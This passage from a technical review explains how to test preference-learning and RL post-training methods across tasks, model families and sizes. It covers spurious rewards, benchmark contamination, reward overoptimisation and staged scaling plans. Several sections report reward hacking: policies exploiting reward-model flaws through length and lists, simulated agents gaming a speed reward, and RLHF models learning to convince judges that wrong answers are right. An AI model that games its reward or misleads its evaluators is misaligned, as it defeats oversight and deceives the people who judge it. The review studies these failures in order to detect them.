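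Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, kept more of the set-up fixed and found smaller differences. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and up to 1.2 in general domains. Better preference data helped much more, adding up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness. Testing only general chat would have suggested that the choice of algorithm hardly matters, and testing only programming that it matters a great deal, though both conclusions could be right for the task tested.

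Checking a method on other tasks is even more important when it was found by searching for high scores on one test. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Holt and colleagues asked a language model to propose new loss functions for preference learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with each proposal, scored it on MT-Bench and gave the language model the score so it could propose a better loss. After many rounds they chose a loss they call DiscoPOP, which blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential loss.

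Picking the best of many candidates on 80 questions inevitably selects for luck as well as quality. Lu and colleagues therefore used DiscoPOP to train new models on tasks outside the search, including Reddit summarization and IMDb sentiment, and it remained competitive with or better than the established losses. This is the right kind of check because it repeats the training as well as the test. They also found a weakness that they would have missed on the original task with the original setting of β = 0.05. DiscoPOP had trouble converging when β was very low or very high, probably because the whole search had used that one value.

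### Random rewards that worked on one family

A result can hold at several model sizes and on several tests but still fail in another model family. The best-known case comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. RLVR uses no preference pairs or learned reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replaced the correct reward with progressively worse substitutes, and measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

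| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A researcher who tested a new reward signal on this model and saw a gain of 20 points would have had good reason to think the signal worked.

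Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models in the same way. The general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, though smaller models benefited less from random rewards. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly had no effect or made the models worse. Models in the same family behaved alike, so a test on a second Qwen model would have given false reassurance. They also tried two published methods, one that uses majority votes as labels and one that trains on a single example. Both worked about as well as correct rewards on Qwen models but often did not improve the others.

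Testing on newer questions would have given reason to doubt the result even without trying another model family. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and training with correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions appeared after the models' training cutoff, the substitute rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

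### Why a coin toss might help

If rewards are random, their effects on the policy should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue in the current version of their paper that the clipping rule GRPO takes from PPO prevents this. If the rule stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to do.

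Qwen2.5-Math tends to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9 per cent of its answers with code were correct before training, compared with 28.0 per cent of those without. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent.

A rough calculation suggests that more frequent use of code explains only part of the gain. If answers with and without code each kept the same accuracy, raising the share with code from 65 to 90 per cent would add about 8 points. Even if every answer used code, the gain would be 11.5 points, little more than half of the 21.4 that random rewards produced. These estimates may also be too high, because the model may use code mainly on problems that it finds easier anyway.

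Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected contamination and tested for it by giving models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asking for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6 per cent, without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Both models scored zero on completing problems from a May 2025 test, which neither could have seen. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems.

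To test whether this explained the gains, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new arithmetic problems generated by a program they wrote. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that spurious rewards help the model recall answers it has memorised, and that mathematical ability alone can't explain the effect.

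They also found that the base Qwen models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, which the models had not seen in training. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy the models already had without the template. An experimenter can check for this without any training by testing the starting model with several prompt formats, and can then use the best one as the baseline.

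The evidence of contamination is strong, but the arithmetic test doesn't prove that memorization caused all of the gain. Long sums with decimal answers are very different from competition problems, and habits such as writing code may help with one but not the other. A fairer test would use new competition problems like those in MATH-500.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They derive an upper limit on how much clipping contributes and conclude that this is too little for the model to learn from. In their account, clipping makes the policy's answers less varied, which alone doesn't guarantee better ones. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, and argue that contamination can't be the full explanation. However, QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen, so only Llama is a separate model family, and most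 of their experiments again use MATH-500. They suggest that stronger models are harmed less when random rewards happen to favour wrong answers. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

More recent results are more complicated. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation and looks for the parts of the Qwen network that retrieve stored answers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that the outcome depends on the training prompts, and that random rewards on a broad range of prompts make the policy less certain and badly damage its abilities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of an OLMo 2 model identical stored answers and random rewards, but their results still differed. Luck in which answers earned a reward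 can't explain the difference, so something about the model being trained must matter.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that it is unresolved, because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. It finds that the studies agree on two points: a model's existing tendencies can outweigh the reward, and a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. These two points are enough to decide how to test a new method, whichever explanation is right.

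### What carries over to preference learning

These experiments used checkable answers and GRPO, so they don't show that random preference labels would improve a model. PPO with a learned reward is the closest case, since it has the same clipping rule and also learns from fresh outputs. DPO has no such rule. If its labels are random, each pair is as likely to have one label as the other, and the average loss is

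−½ log σ(βΔ) − ½ log σ(−βΔ)

where Δ is, as before, the difference between the two outputs' log ratios of policy to reference probability. This loss is lowest when Δ is zero, which is where training starts. With random labels, DPO should therefore leave the model's preferences about where they were, apart from labels that it memorises.

Shuffled labels are a good control. The experimenter swaps the preferred and rejected outputs in a random half of the pairs, trains again with the same settings and compares the results. If the shuffled version gains nearly as much, the preferences did not cause the improvement. This outcome is most likely with methods such as ORPO, which also train directly on the preferred outputs, because if both outputs in a pair are decent, the model may learn a useful format or style from either one.

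The warning about habits from earlier training applies fully to preference learning, so a model's name and parameter count are not enough to say what a result applies to. Meng and colleagues compared methods on two versions of Mistral 7B, a base model they had fine-tuned on open chat data and the developer's own instruction-tuned release. On Arena-Hard, a test of 500 difficult requests, DPO beat a method called CPO by 10.4 to 6.9 per cent on the first version, but CPO won by 22.6 to 16.3 per cent on the second. The preference pairs also differed, so the starting model may not be the only cause.

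Li's study needs a check on another family for the same reasons, especially as GSM8K dates from 2021, well before the Qwen 2.5 models.

### The cheapest check for each failure

Most of these problems would have come to light with little or no extra training.

| Misleading result | Check that would have exposed it | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO leads at 7 billion parameters | Score the saved answers under both matching rules and read a sample | None |
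| SimPO is far behind at 1.5 billion | Repeat the run with a β and γ that its authors recommend | One run of about 14 minutes |
| The order of methods changes on MATH | Compare the spread with the standard error | None |
| DiscoPOP suits its original task and β | Train on a second task with a lower and a higher β | Two runs |
| Random rewards seem to teach mathematics | Test the starting model without the template, and use problems newer than the model | None |
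| A new reward signal works on Qwen | Train Qwen with random rewards, and train a model from another family with the new signal | Two runs |

A new preference-learning method needs only a small set of equivalent checks. The experimenter compares it with one well-tuned rival in the original setting, then repeats the comparison three times, changing only the task, only the model family or only the model size. With three seeds for each method, that takes 24 runs. Testing every combination of two tasks, two families and two sizes would take 48. The shorter plan can miss a problem that appears only when two things change together, but if the ranking reverses, the experimenter can tell which change was responsible. A shuffled-label control in the original setting adds three runs.

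The larger runs take much more GPU time. At Li's speeds, a run at 1.5 billion parameters takes 14 minutes with SimPO and 20 with DPO, so all 18 runs at that size would take about 5 GPU-hours. The six runs at 7 billion would take about 35 GPU-hours. Changing the task and the model family first makes sense, because a method that fails either check at the small size may not be worth testing at the larger one.

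## Reward overoptimisation and failures that small runs can miss

A method can keep its rank at every model size and still do harm at the largest, if the largest model exploits a flaw in the reward that smaller models did not. Researchers have measured reward overoptimisation more carefully than other such failures. This is the decline in true reward that AlpacaFarm's noisy judges reproduced. Small models have been very useful for measuring it, but are much less reliable for showing that it won't happen in larger ones.

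### A reward model that plays the part of people

Human judges make overoptimisation expensive to study, because the experimenter has to estimate the true reward at many points along each run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true reward. The experiment had three steps:

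1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. In each of 100,000 pairs, the gold model's favourite became the preferred answer.
2. The team trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation.
3. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of these smaller reward models, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the learned and the true reward.

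For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from the number of samples. It is log n − (n − 1)/n (strictly, this is an upper limit), or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, the results fit two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen. The second formula can't be right very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried gave worse forecasts.

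One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored far above the sponge but the gold model scored far below. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model is therefore an imperfect stand-in for a person, and the experiment can't measure such errors because it defines the gold model's score as the true reward.

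### Where the true reward peaks

For best-of-n, the true reward peaks where the slope of the formula, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues show their coefficients only in graphs, so the table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
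| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

An experimenter who stopped at 100 samples would see only improvement. If a better reward model lowers β by a quarter, to 0.15, the peak moves to about 180,000 samples, more than a hundred times as many. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore push the decline beyond the sample sizes the experimenter can test, without removing it.

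For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 1.8 and occurs at 20 nats. Lowering β to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to 106 nats.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Among answers with a given learned score, the average true reward is that score multiplied by

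Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a third of the true reward's variance, 75 per cent of any rise in the learned score is a rise in the true reward. The true reward therefore rises more slowly than the learned score, but it never falls. It can fall only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

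Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, and a policy can move away from the reference model in ways unrelated to the reward. The reward–KL frontier is therefore safest for comparing similar algorithms.

### Larger reward models, more labels and larger policies

As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. These trends let an experimenter forecast the peak for a larger reward model from several smaller ones. But two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than chance and didn't fit the curve.

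Data had a similar threshold, with reward models of every size staying close to chance below about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A pilot with 1,000 labels could therefore make a good method look useless.

Gao and colleagues found no equally tidy rule for how α and β change with the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives one for the height of the peak instead. The gold model there has 70 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each reward model, the experimenters recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. If M is the number of comparisons, the peak followed

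peak = a + b√(log M)

With the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and clean labels, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for one based on √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line. A formula based on log M did almost as well, and the difference between the two formulas was significant only for the two larger reward models. With random errors in a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95 or 96 per cent.

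The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9 per cent as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did. The accompanying theory suggests the useful amount of KL grows with log M, so doubling the labels justifies only about 0.7 nats more KL. These estimates help with planning, but the experimenters selected and reweighted stored answers without training a policy, so nobody knows yet whether PPO follows the same rule.

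The effect of policy size is less certain because Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same reward models. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between learned and true reward was about the same. Gao and colleagues caution that neither policy could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and that the trends may not hold for policies that can.

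Their formula also gives a reason to keep collecting labels during training. Suppose the experimenter trains a new reward model at each of k stages, each stage covers a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same. The total is then

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4, four stages would raise the reward from 1.8 to 4.0. That is probably too optimistic. Gao and colleagues didn't test the assumptions, and they note that the formula must fail when the stages become very short.

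### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several can protect the policy from the errors of any one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a design much like Gao and colleagues', but with public models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the reward models 7 million to 1.3 billion. In one version they flipped 25 per cent of the labels, the same rate as AlpacaFarm's simulator. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds.

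They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five reward models give a bad answer scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all give a good answer 1.2. The bad answer ranks higher on the average (1.4 to 1.2), but the good answer ranks higher on the lowest score (1.2 to 0.9) and on the average minus half the variance (1.2 to 1.08).

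With best-of-n, true reward did not decline under the two cautious rules up to 12,500 samples, with or without flipped labels. It did decline under the plain average when a quarter of the labels were flipped. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot.

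These gains are useful, but 12,500 samples correspond to only 8.4 nats. Perhaps no decline appeared because the ensembles moved the peak further out, as a lower β would.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results with human labels in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with five random seeds per size. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. On the two tasks with human preferences, reward models of the same size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation below 1 percentage point. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, a problem the usual accuracy test did not reveal.

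Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by an ensemble of this kind, made up of 3-billion-parameter reward models, beat the starting model's 90.0 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and single reward models averaged 85.3 per cent.

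But the ensembles didn't stop the policy from exploiting errors that all their members shared. In assistant conversations, only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were in a list format. After RLHF with an ensemble, the figure was about 50 per cent. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. On a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Every rule for combining scores depends on disagreement between the reward models, so none can help when all five are wrong in the same way.

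The choice of true reward probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. If Coste and colleagues' gold model gave higher scores to long answers, a policy that wrote longer ones counted as succeeding. Eisenstein and colleagues could identify the same kind of change as a fault because they compared the outputs with the human data. They also measured less exploitation when the judge was a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences as the smaller ones, than when it was PaLM 2, a Google language model that hadn't seen those preferences. An experimenter who uses a large reward model as the true reward should therefore train it on separate data, and preferably start from a different pretrained model.

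### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but too much optimisation can still make its outputs worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They tested DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC, each with seven values of β. As the KL divergence increased, the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

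Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data don't show which is right.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did worst. With the same settings, it moved much further from the reference model, began to overoptimise almost immediately and relied more heavily on length. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. In this case a small run would have exaggerated the danger, and a team that relied on it might have restricted the larger model too tightly.

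Part of the cause doesn't depend on model size, so a toy experiment is enough to show that it can occur. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference model writes equally often. The data contain two labels, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other ranking the second above the first. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two answers, and it is lowest when they are equal. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 therefore give the same loss as 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, even if the third answer is nonsense. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy decision tree with a single preference pair, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

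### Loopholes that only larger agents found

Evidence from outside language modelling also suggests that small runs can miss failures. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards, varying network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward separately.

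For five of the nine rewards, larger agents ended up with a lower true reward. For four of those five, agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy, and the true reward dropped sharply.

The clearest example is a motorway where the agent controls cars joining from a slip road. The goal was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Small agents merged, which slowed the traffic a little. Large agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 20 cars drive at 25 metres per second when nobody joins, and one merging car slows all 21 cars to 22 metres per second. If that car stops on the slip road instead, the average speed is 23.8 metres per second (500/21), so the reward is higher even though the car never completes its journey.

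Results from the small agents showed no sign of this, and extrapolating from them would have predicted that the same trend would continue. Checking how well the flawed reward correlated with the true one might not have helped either. Pan and colleagues measured that correlation in four cases, and it was negative only in the motorway example.

These agents were not language models, and the researchers deliberately chose wrong rewards, so the five-out-of-nine figure can't be used to estimate how common such failures are in RLHF. The study does show that a failure can be absent at one size and severe at the next. Longer training also caused a failure in Riverraid, where the reward put too little weight on smooth movement. As training continued, the true reward first rose and then fell.

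The four main results on size seem to conflict until we look at what the experimenters held fixed.

| What grew | What stayed the same | Effect on overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 3 million to 3 billion parameters (Gao and colleagues) | Policy | Less |
| Policy, 1.2 to 6 billion (Gao and colleagues) | Reward model | About the same |
| Policy trained with DPO and its relatives, 1 to 6.9 billion (Rafailov and colleagues) | Preference data | Less |
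| Agent's network (Pan and colleagues) | Flawed reward formula | More for five of nine rewards |

In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger network improves both. In the simulated tasks, only the agent improved, and the loophole in its reward remained. Scaling up is plausibly most dangerous when the policy improves but the reward doesn't. That applies to a scripted reward and to a reward model that a team reuses with a larger policy. It may also apply to human judges, who don't become more perceptive when the model they are judging gets larger.

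### Lost ability and persuasive mistakes

Failures seen in small models can also disappear in larger ones. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard benchmarks but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A team that had tested only small models would have concluded that preference training makes models less capable, and might have abandoned it.

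Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. A simulated judge with access to the true reward can't reproduce this failure, because the policy can't fool it. A very small model may also be unable to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, even if its training rewards the attempt.

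Judges' approval rate can rise even when a model's accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training. Before training, judges accept 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is 60 per cent. After training, they accept 45 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and the rate rises to 70 per cent entirely because they miss more mistakes. To detect this, the experimenter needs questions with known answers, judges who don't know those answers, and a separate count of the wrong answers the judges accept.

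### How much a clean small run proves

If a small run shows no sign of failure, how much that should reassure an experimenter depends on how likely the run was to reveal the failure. Suppose the experimenter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the large model will exploit the reward, and that the small run never raises a false alarm. If the run would reveal the failure 30 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability only to 41 per cent (0.35/0.85). If it would reveal the failure 90 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to 9 per cent (0.05/0.55). Repeating the weaker test with new seeds adds little if the small model is too small to find the loophole.

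The best way to find out whether a small run can expose flaws in a reward model is to plant one. The experimenter adds a known flaw, such as a bonus for length or for a particular phrase, and checks whether the small policy learns to exploit it. If the policy doesn't exploit an easy flaw, its good behaviour under the real reward is very weak evidence that the real reward is sound. Planting several flaws of increasing difficulty would show roughly how hard a flaw can be before the policy fails to exploit it.

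The experiment also needs to optimise the policy hard enough to make it fail. An experimenter can weaken the KL penalty, train well past the planned stopping point, or increase n in best-of-n until the true reward starts to fall. Finding the peak shows how much safety margin the planned settings leave. If the true reward never falls, the result applies only to the range tested. Small samples can also miss rare exploits. If an exploit appears in one output per thousand, 100 ordinary samples will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, while 1,000 will include it about 63 per cent of the time. If the reward model overrates the exploit, best-of-1,000 will then tend to select it.

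A trend across model sizes is more informative than a clean result at one size. The experimenter should enlarge the policy and the reward model separately, because when both grow together, a more robust reward model can hide the policy's growing ability to exploit it. A judge trained on different data should score the outputs at every size. The experimenter should also record simple measures of length, lists, copied text and omitted numbers, since these revealed shared errors that five reward models had missed. Even with these checks, the results from the motorway agents are a reason not to extrapolate a smooth trend far beyond the largest model tested.

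## Moving up in steps to the full-size model

Pan and colleagues' motorway agents switched strategy between one size and the next. A team that jumps from a small model straight to the largest would discover such a switch only after paying for the full run. Repeating the comparison at several intermediate sizes gives the team a chance to notice it earlier. Each step costs more than the last, so the team also needs to decide beforehand when to stop.

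Three model sizes below the target are a sensible minimum. A straight line fits any two points, so it takes a third size to check whether a trend is steady.

### A plan for one new loss

Suppose a team has a new preference loss and wants to know whether it beats DPO by at least 1.5 percentage points on a 32-billion-parameter model, since a smaller gain wouldn't justify switching. The team picks models of 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters from the same family and trains them all on the same preference pairs, so runs at these sizes take about 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 as much compute as a full-size run.

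| Step | Runs for each method | Cost for both methods, in full-size runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16 settings, then 5 new seeds | 0.66 |
| 2 billion | 9 settings, then 5 new seeds | 1.75 |
| 2 billion, held-out dataset | 9 settings, then 5 new seeds | 1.75 |
| 8 billion | 9 settings, then 6 new seeds | 7.50 |
| 32 billion | 3 learning rates for a fifth of the training, then 2 full runs | 5.20 |
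| Total | | 16.86 |

The team spends only a quarter of the budget before it trains a model larger than 2 billion parameters. Running nine settings and six seeds of each method at the full size of 32 billion parameters would take 30 runs.

The held-out dataset contains preference pairs for a different task, and the team doesn't look at results on it while designing the loss. Once the loss is designed, the team may tune the learning rate and β on this dataset, because good settings often fail to carry over between datasets, but it may not change the loss itself. If the loss fails and the team repairs it, the repaired version needs a new held-out dataset, because the first one has now been used in development.

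After the 8-billion step, the team looks at how the gain over DPO has changed with size. Suppose one candidate loss gains 3, 2 and 1 points over DPO at the three sizes, and another gains 1, 1.5 and 2. At 0.5 billion the first looks three times as good. Each model is four times as large as the last, so the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and a straight line fitted to the three gains g₁, g₂ and g₃ gives

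forecast gain at 32 billion = −(2/3)g₁ + (1/3)g₂ + (4/3)g₃

The forecast is 0 points for the first loss and 2.5 for the second.

These forecasts are rough. If seeds vary as much as they did in Li's three repaired DPO runs, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, each forecast has a standard error of 0.68 points. The 95 per cent intervals then run from −1.3 to 1.3 for the first loss and from 1.2 to 3.8 for the second. With the standard deviation of 2.27 points from Li's sweep, the intervals would be three times as wide and the team couldn't tell the two losses apart. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues unchanged from 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the plan still includes runs at full size.

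### Rules for stopping

A team that likes its own method can always find a reason to carry on, such as one more seed or a bigger model that might suit it better. It can also stop too soon in the other direction. If the two losses were equally good and the team declared success at the first of three sizes to give a p-value below 0.05, it would have a 14 per cent chance of a false success. Rules written down before the first run prevent both. For this plan they could be:

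1. After 0.5 billion, stop only if no setting of the new loss improves on the starting model. Methods can change places as models grow, so losing to DPO at this size isn't a good enough reason to give up.
2. After 2 billion, stop if the loss clearly trails DPO at both sizes and the gap isn't closing, or if it clearly trails DPO on the held-out dataset.
3. After 8 billion, stop if the whole interval for the forecast lies below 1.5 points.
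4. At any size, stop if a judge trained on separate data prefers the starting model's outputs, however good the main score looks.

Under these rules, the first candidate stops after the 8-billion step, when the team has used 11.7 of the 16.9 full-size runs. A stricter second rule would have saved more runs by stopping the candidate when its gain fell from 3 points to 2. But the team had only two measurements by then, and a stricter rule would also reject some loss functions whose gains later recover.

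The two full runs of each method at 32 billion parameters are meant to check whether the forecast was badly wrong. They are too few to measure the gain precisely. With a standard deviation of 0.75 points between seeds, the difference between the methods' average scores has a standard error of 0.75 points.

### Forecasting the end of a run from its beginning

Reinforcement-learning runs can be so long that even one full-size run is a large commitment. An experimenter can then train for part of the time and extrapolate the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published in October 2025 by a team working at Meta, reports more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments with this approach. Most of them trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The score was the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that were correct, on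 1,000 problems that the team had kept out of training. The researchers fitted it with a sigmoid curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the score before training. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. A change to the training recipe can raise the ceiling, or it can change only B or C_mid, so that the score approaches the same ceiling with less compute.

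A recipe that leads early can lose later because its ceiling is lower. The table uses made-up values for two recipes that both start at 0.30 and have B = 2. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,500 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.60 and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.428 | 0.360 |
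| 4,000 | 0.475 | 0.450 |
| 8,000 | 0.493 | 0.540 |
| 16,000 | 0.498 | 0.582 |
| 100,000 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

The slow recipe takes the lead at about 5,000 hours. A team that compared scores at 4,000 hours would have kept the wrong one.

The Meta team saw this happen with two ordinary settings. Small batches of prompts looked better early on, but larger batches overtook them. Raising the answer length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but led to a higher final score.

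The team also worked in steps, first testing single changes for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that point. It ran the stable ones for longer. It then combined the best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. It fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each run and checked the forecast against the rest. Finally, it trained with the full recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the results from the second half.

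Whether a component raised the ceiling or sped up learning depended on the rest of the recipe. Using a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised the basic recipe's fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from the combined recipe made little difference at 8 billion parameters, and reversing most of the other changes also affected the speed of learning more than the ceiling. But the format did help when the team trained a much larger model with the combined recipe. Someone who had tested the combined recipe only at 8 billion parameters might have dropped a component that the larger model benefited from.

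Three repeats of the full recipe gave fitted ceilings that varied by about 0.02 either way, so a difference of that size between two recipes could be chance. The formula also holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data. Because it can forecast the effect of more training but not of a larger model, it doesn't replace testing at increasing model sizes.

### The trouble with estimating a ceiling early

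Nine months later, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, objected that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably until a run levels off. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, where a program can check every move. Most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve, so they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Only their 20-million-parameter models had enough data for a sigmoid fit.

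The formula shows why they have a point. When C is much smaller than C_mid, it is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B

Early scores depend on the ceiling and the midpoint only in combination, so a run with a high ceiling and a late midpoint looks the same as a run with a lower ceiling and an earlier one. For example, two runs might both start at 0.30 with B = 1, one with a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 20,000 GPU-hours, the other with a ceiling of 0.90 and a midpoint of 40,000. After 4,000 GPU-hours their scores are 0.350 and 0.355, a gap that ordinary noise would hide. After 100,000 they are 0.55 and 0.73.

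The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Meta team's successful forecasts mostly covered a doubling of compute, and the longest, for the larger model, went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. A fitted curve can predict the score after the next doubling well and still have the wrong ceiling, because curves with many different ceilings give almost the same score at slightly more compute. The ceilings estimated from the shortest ablations are the least reliable.

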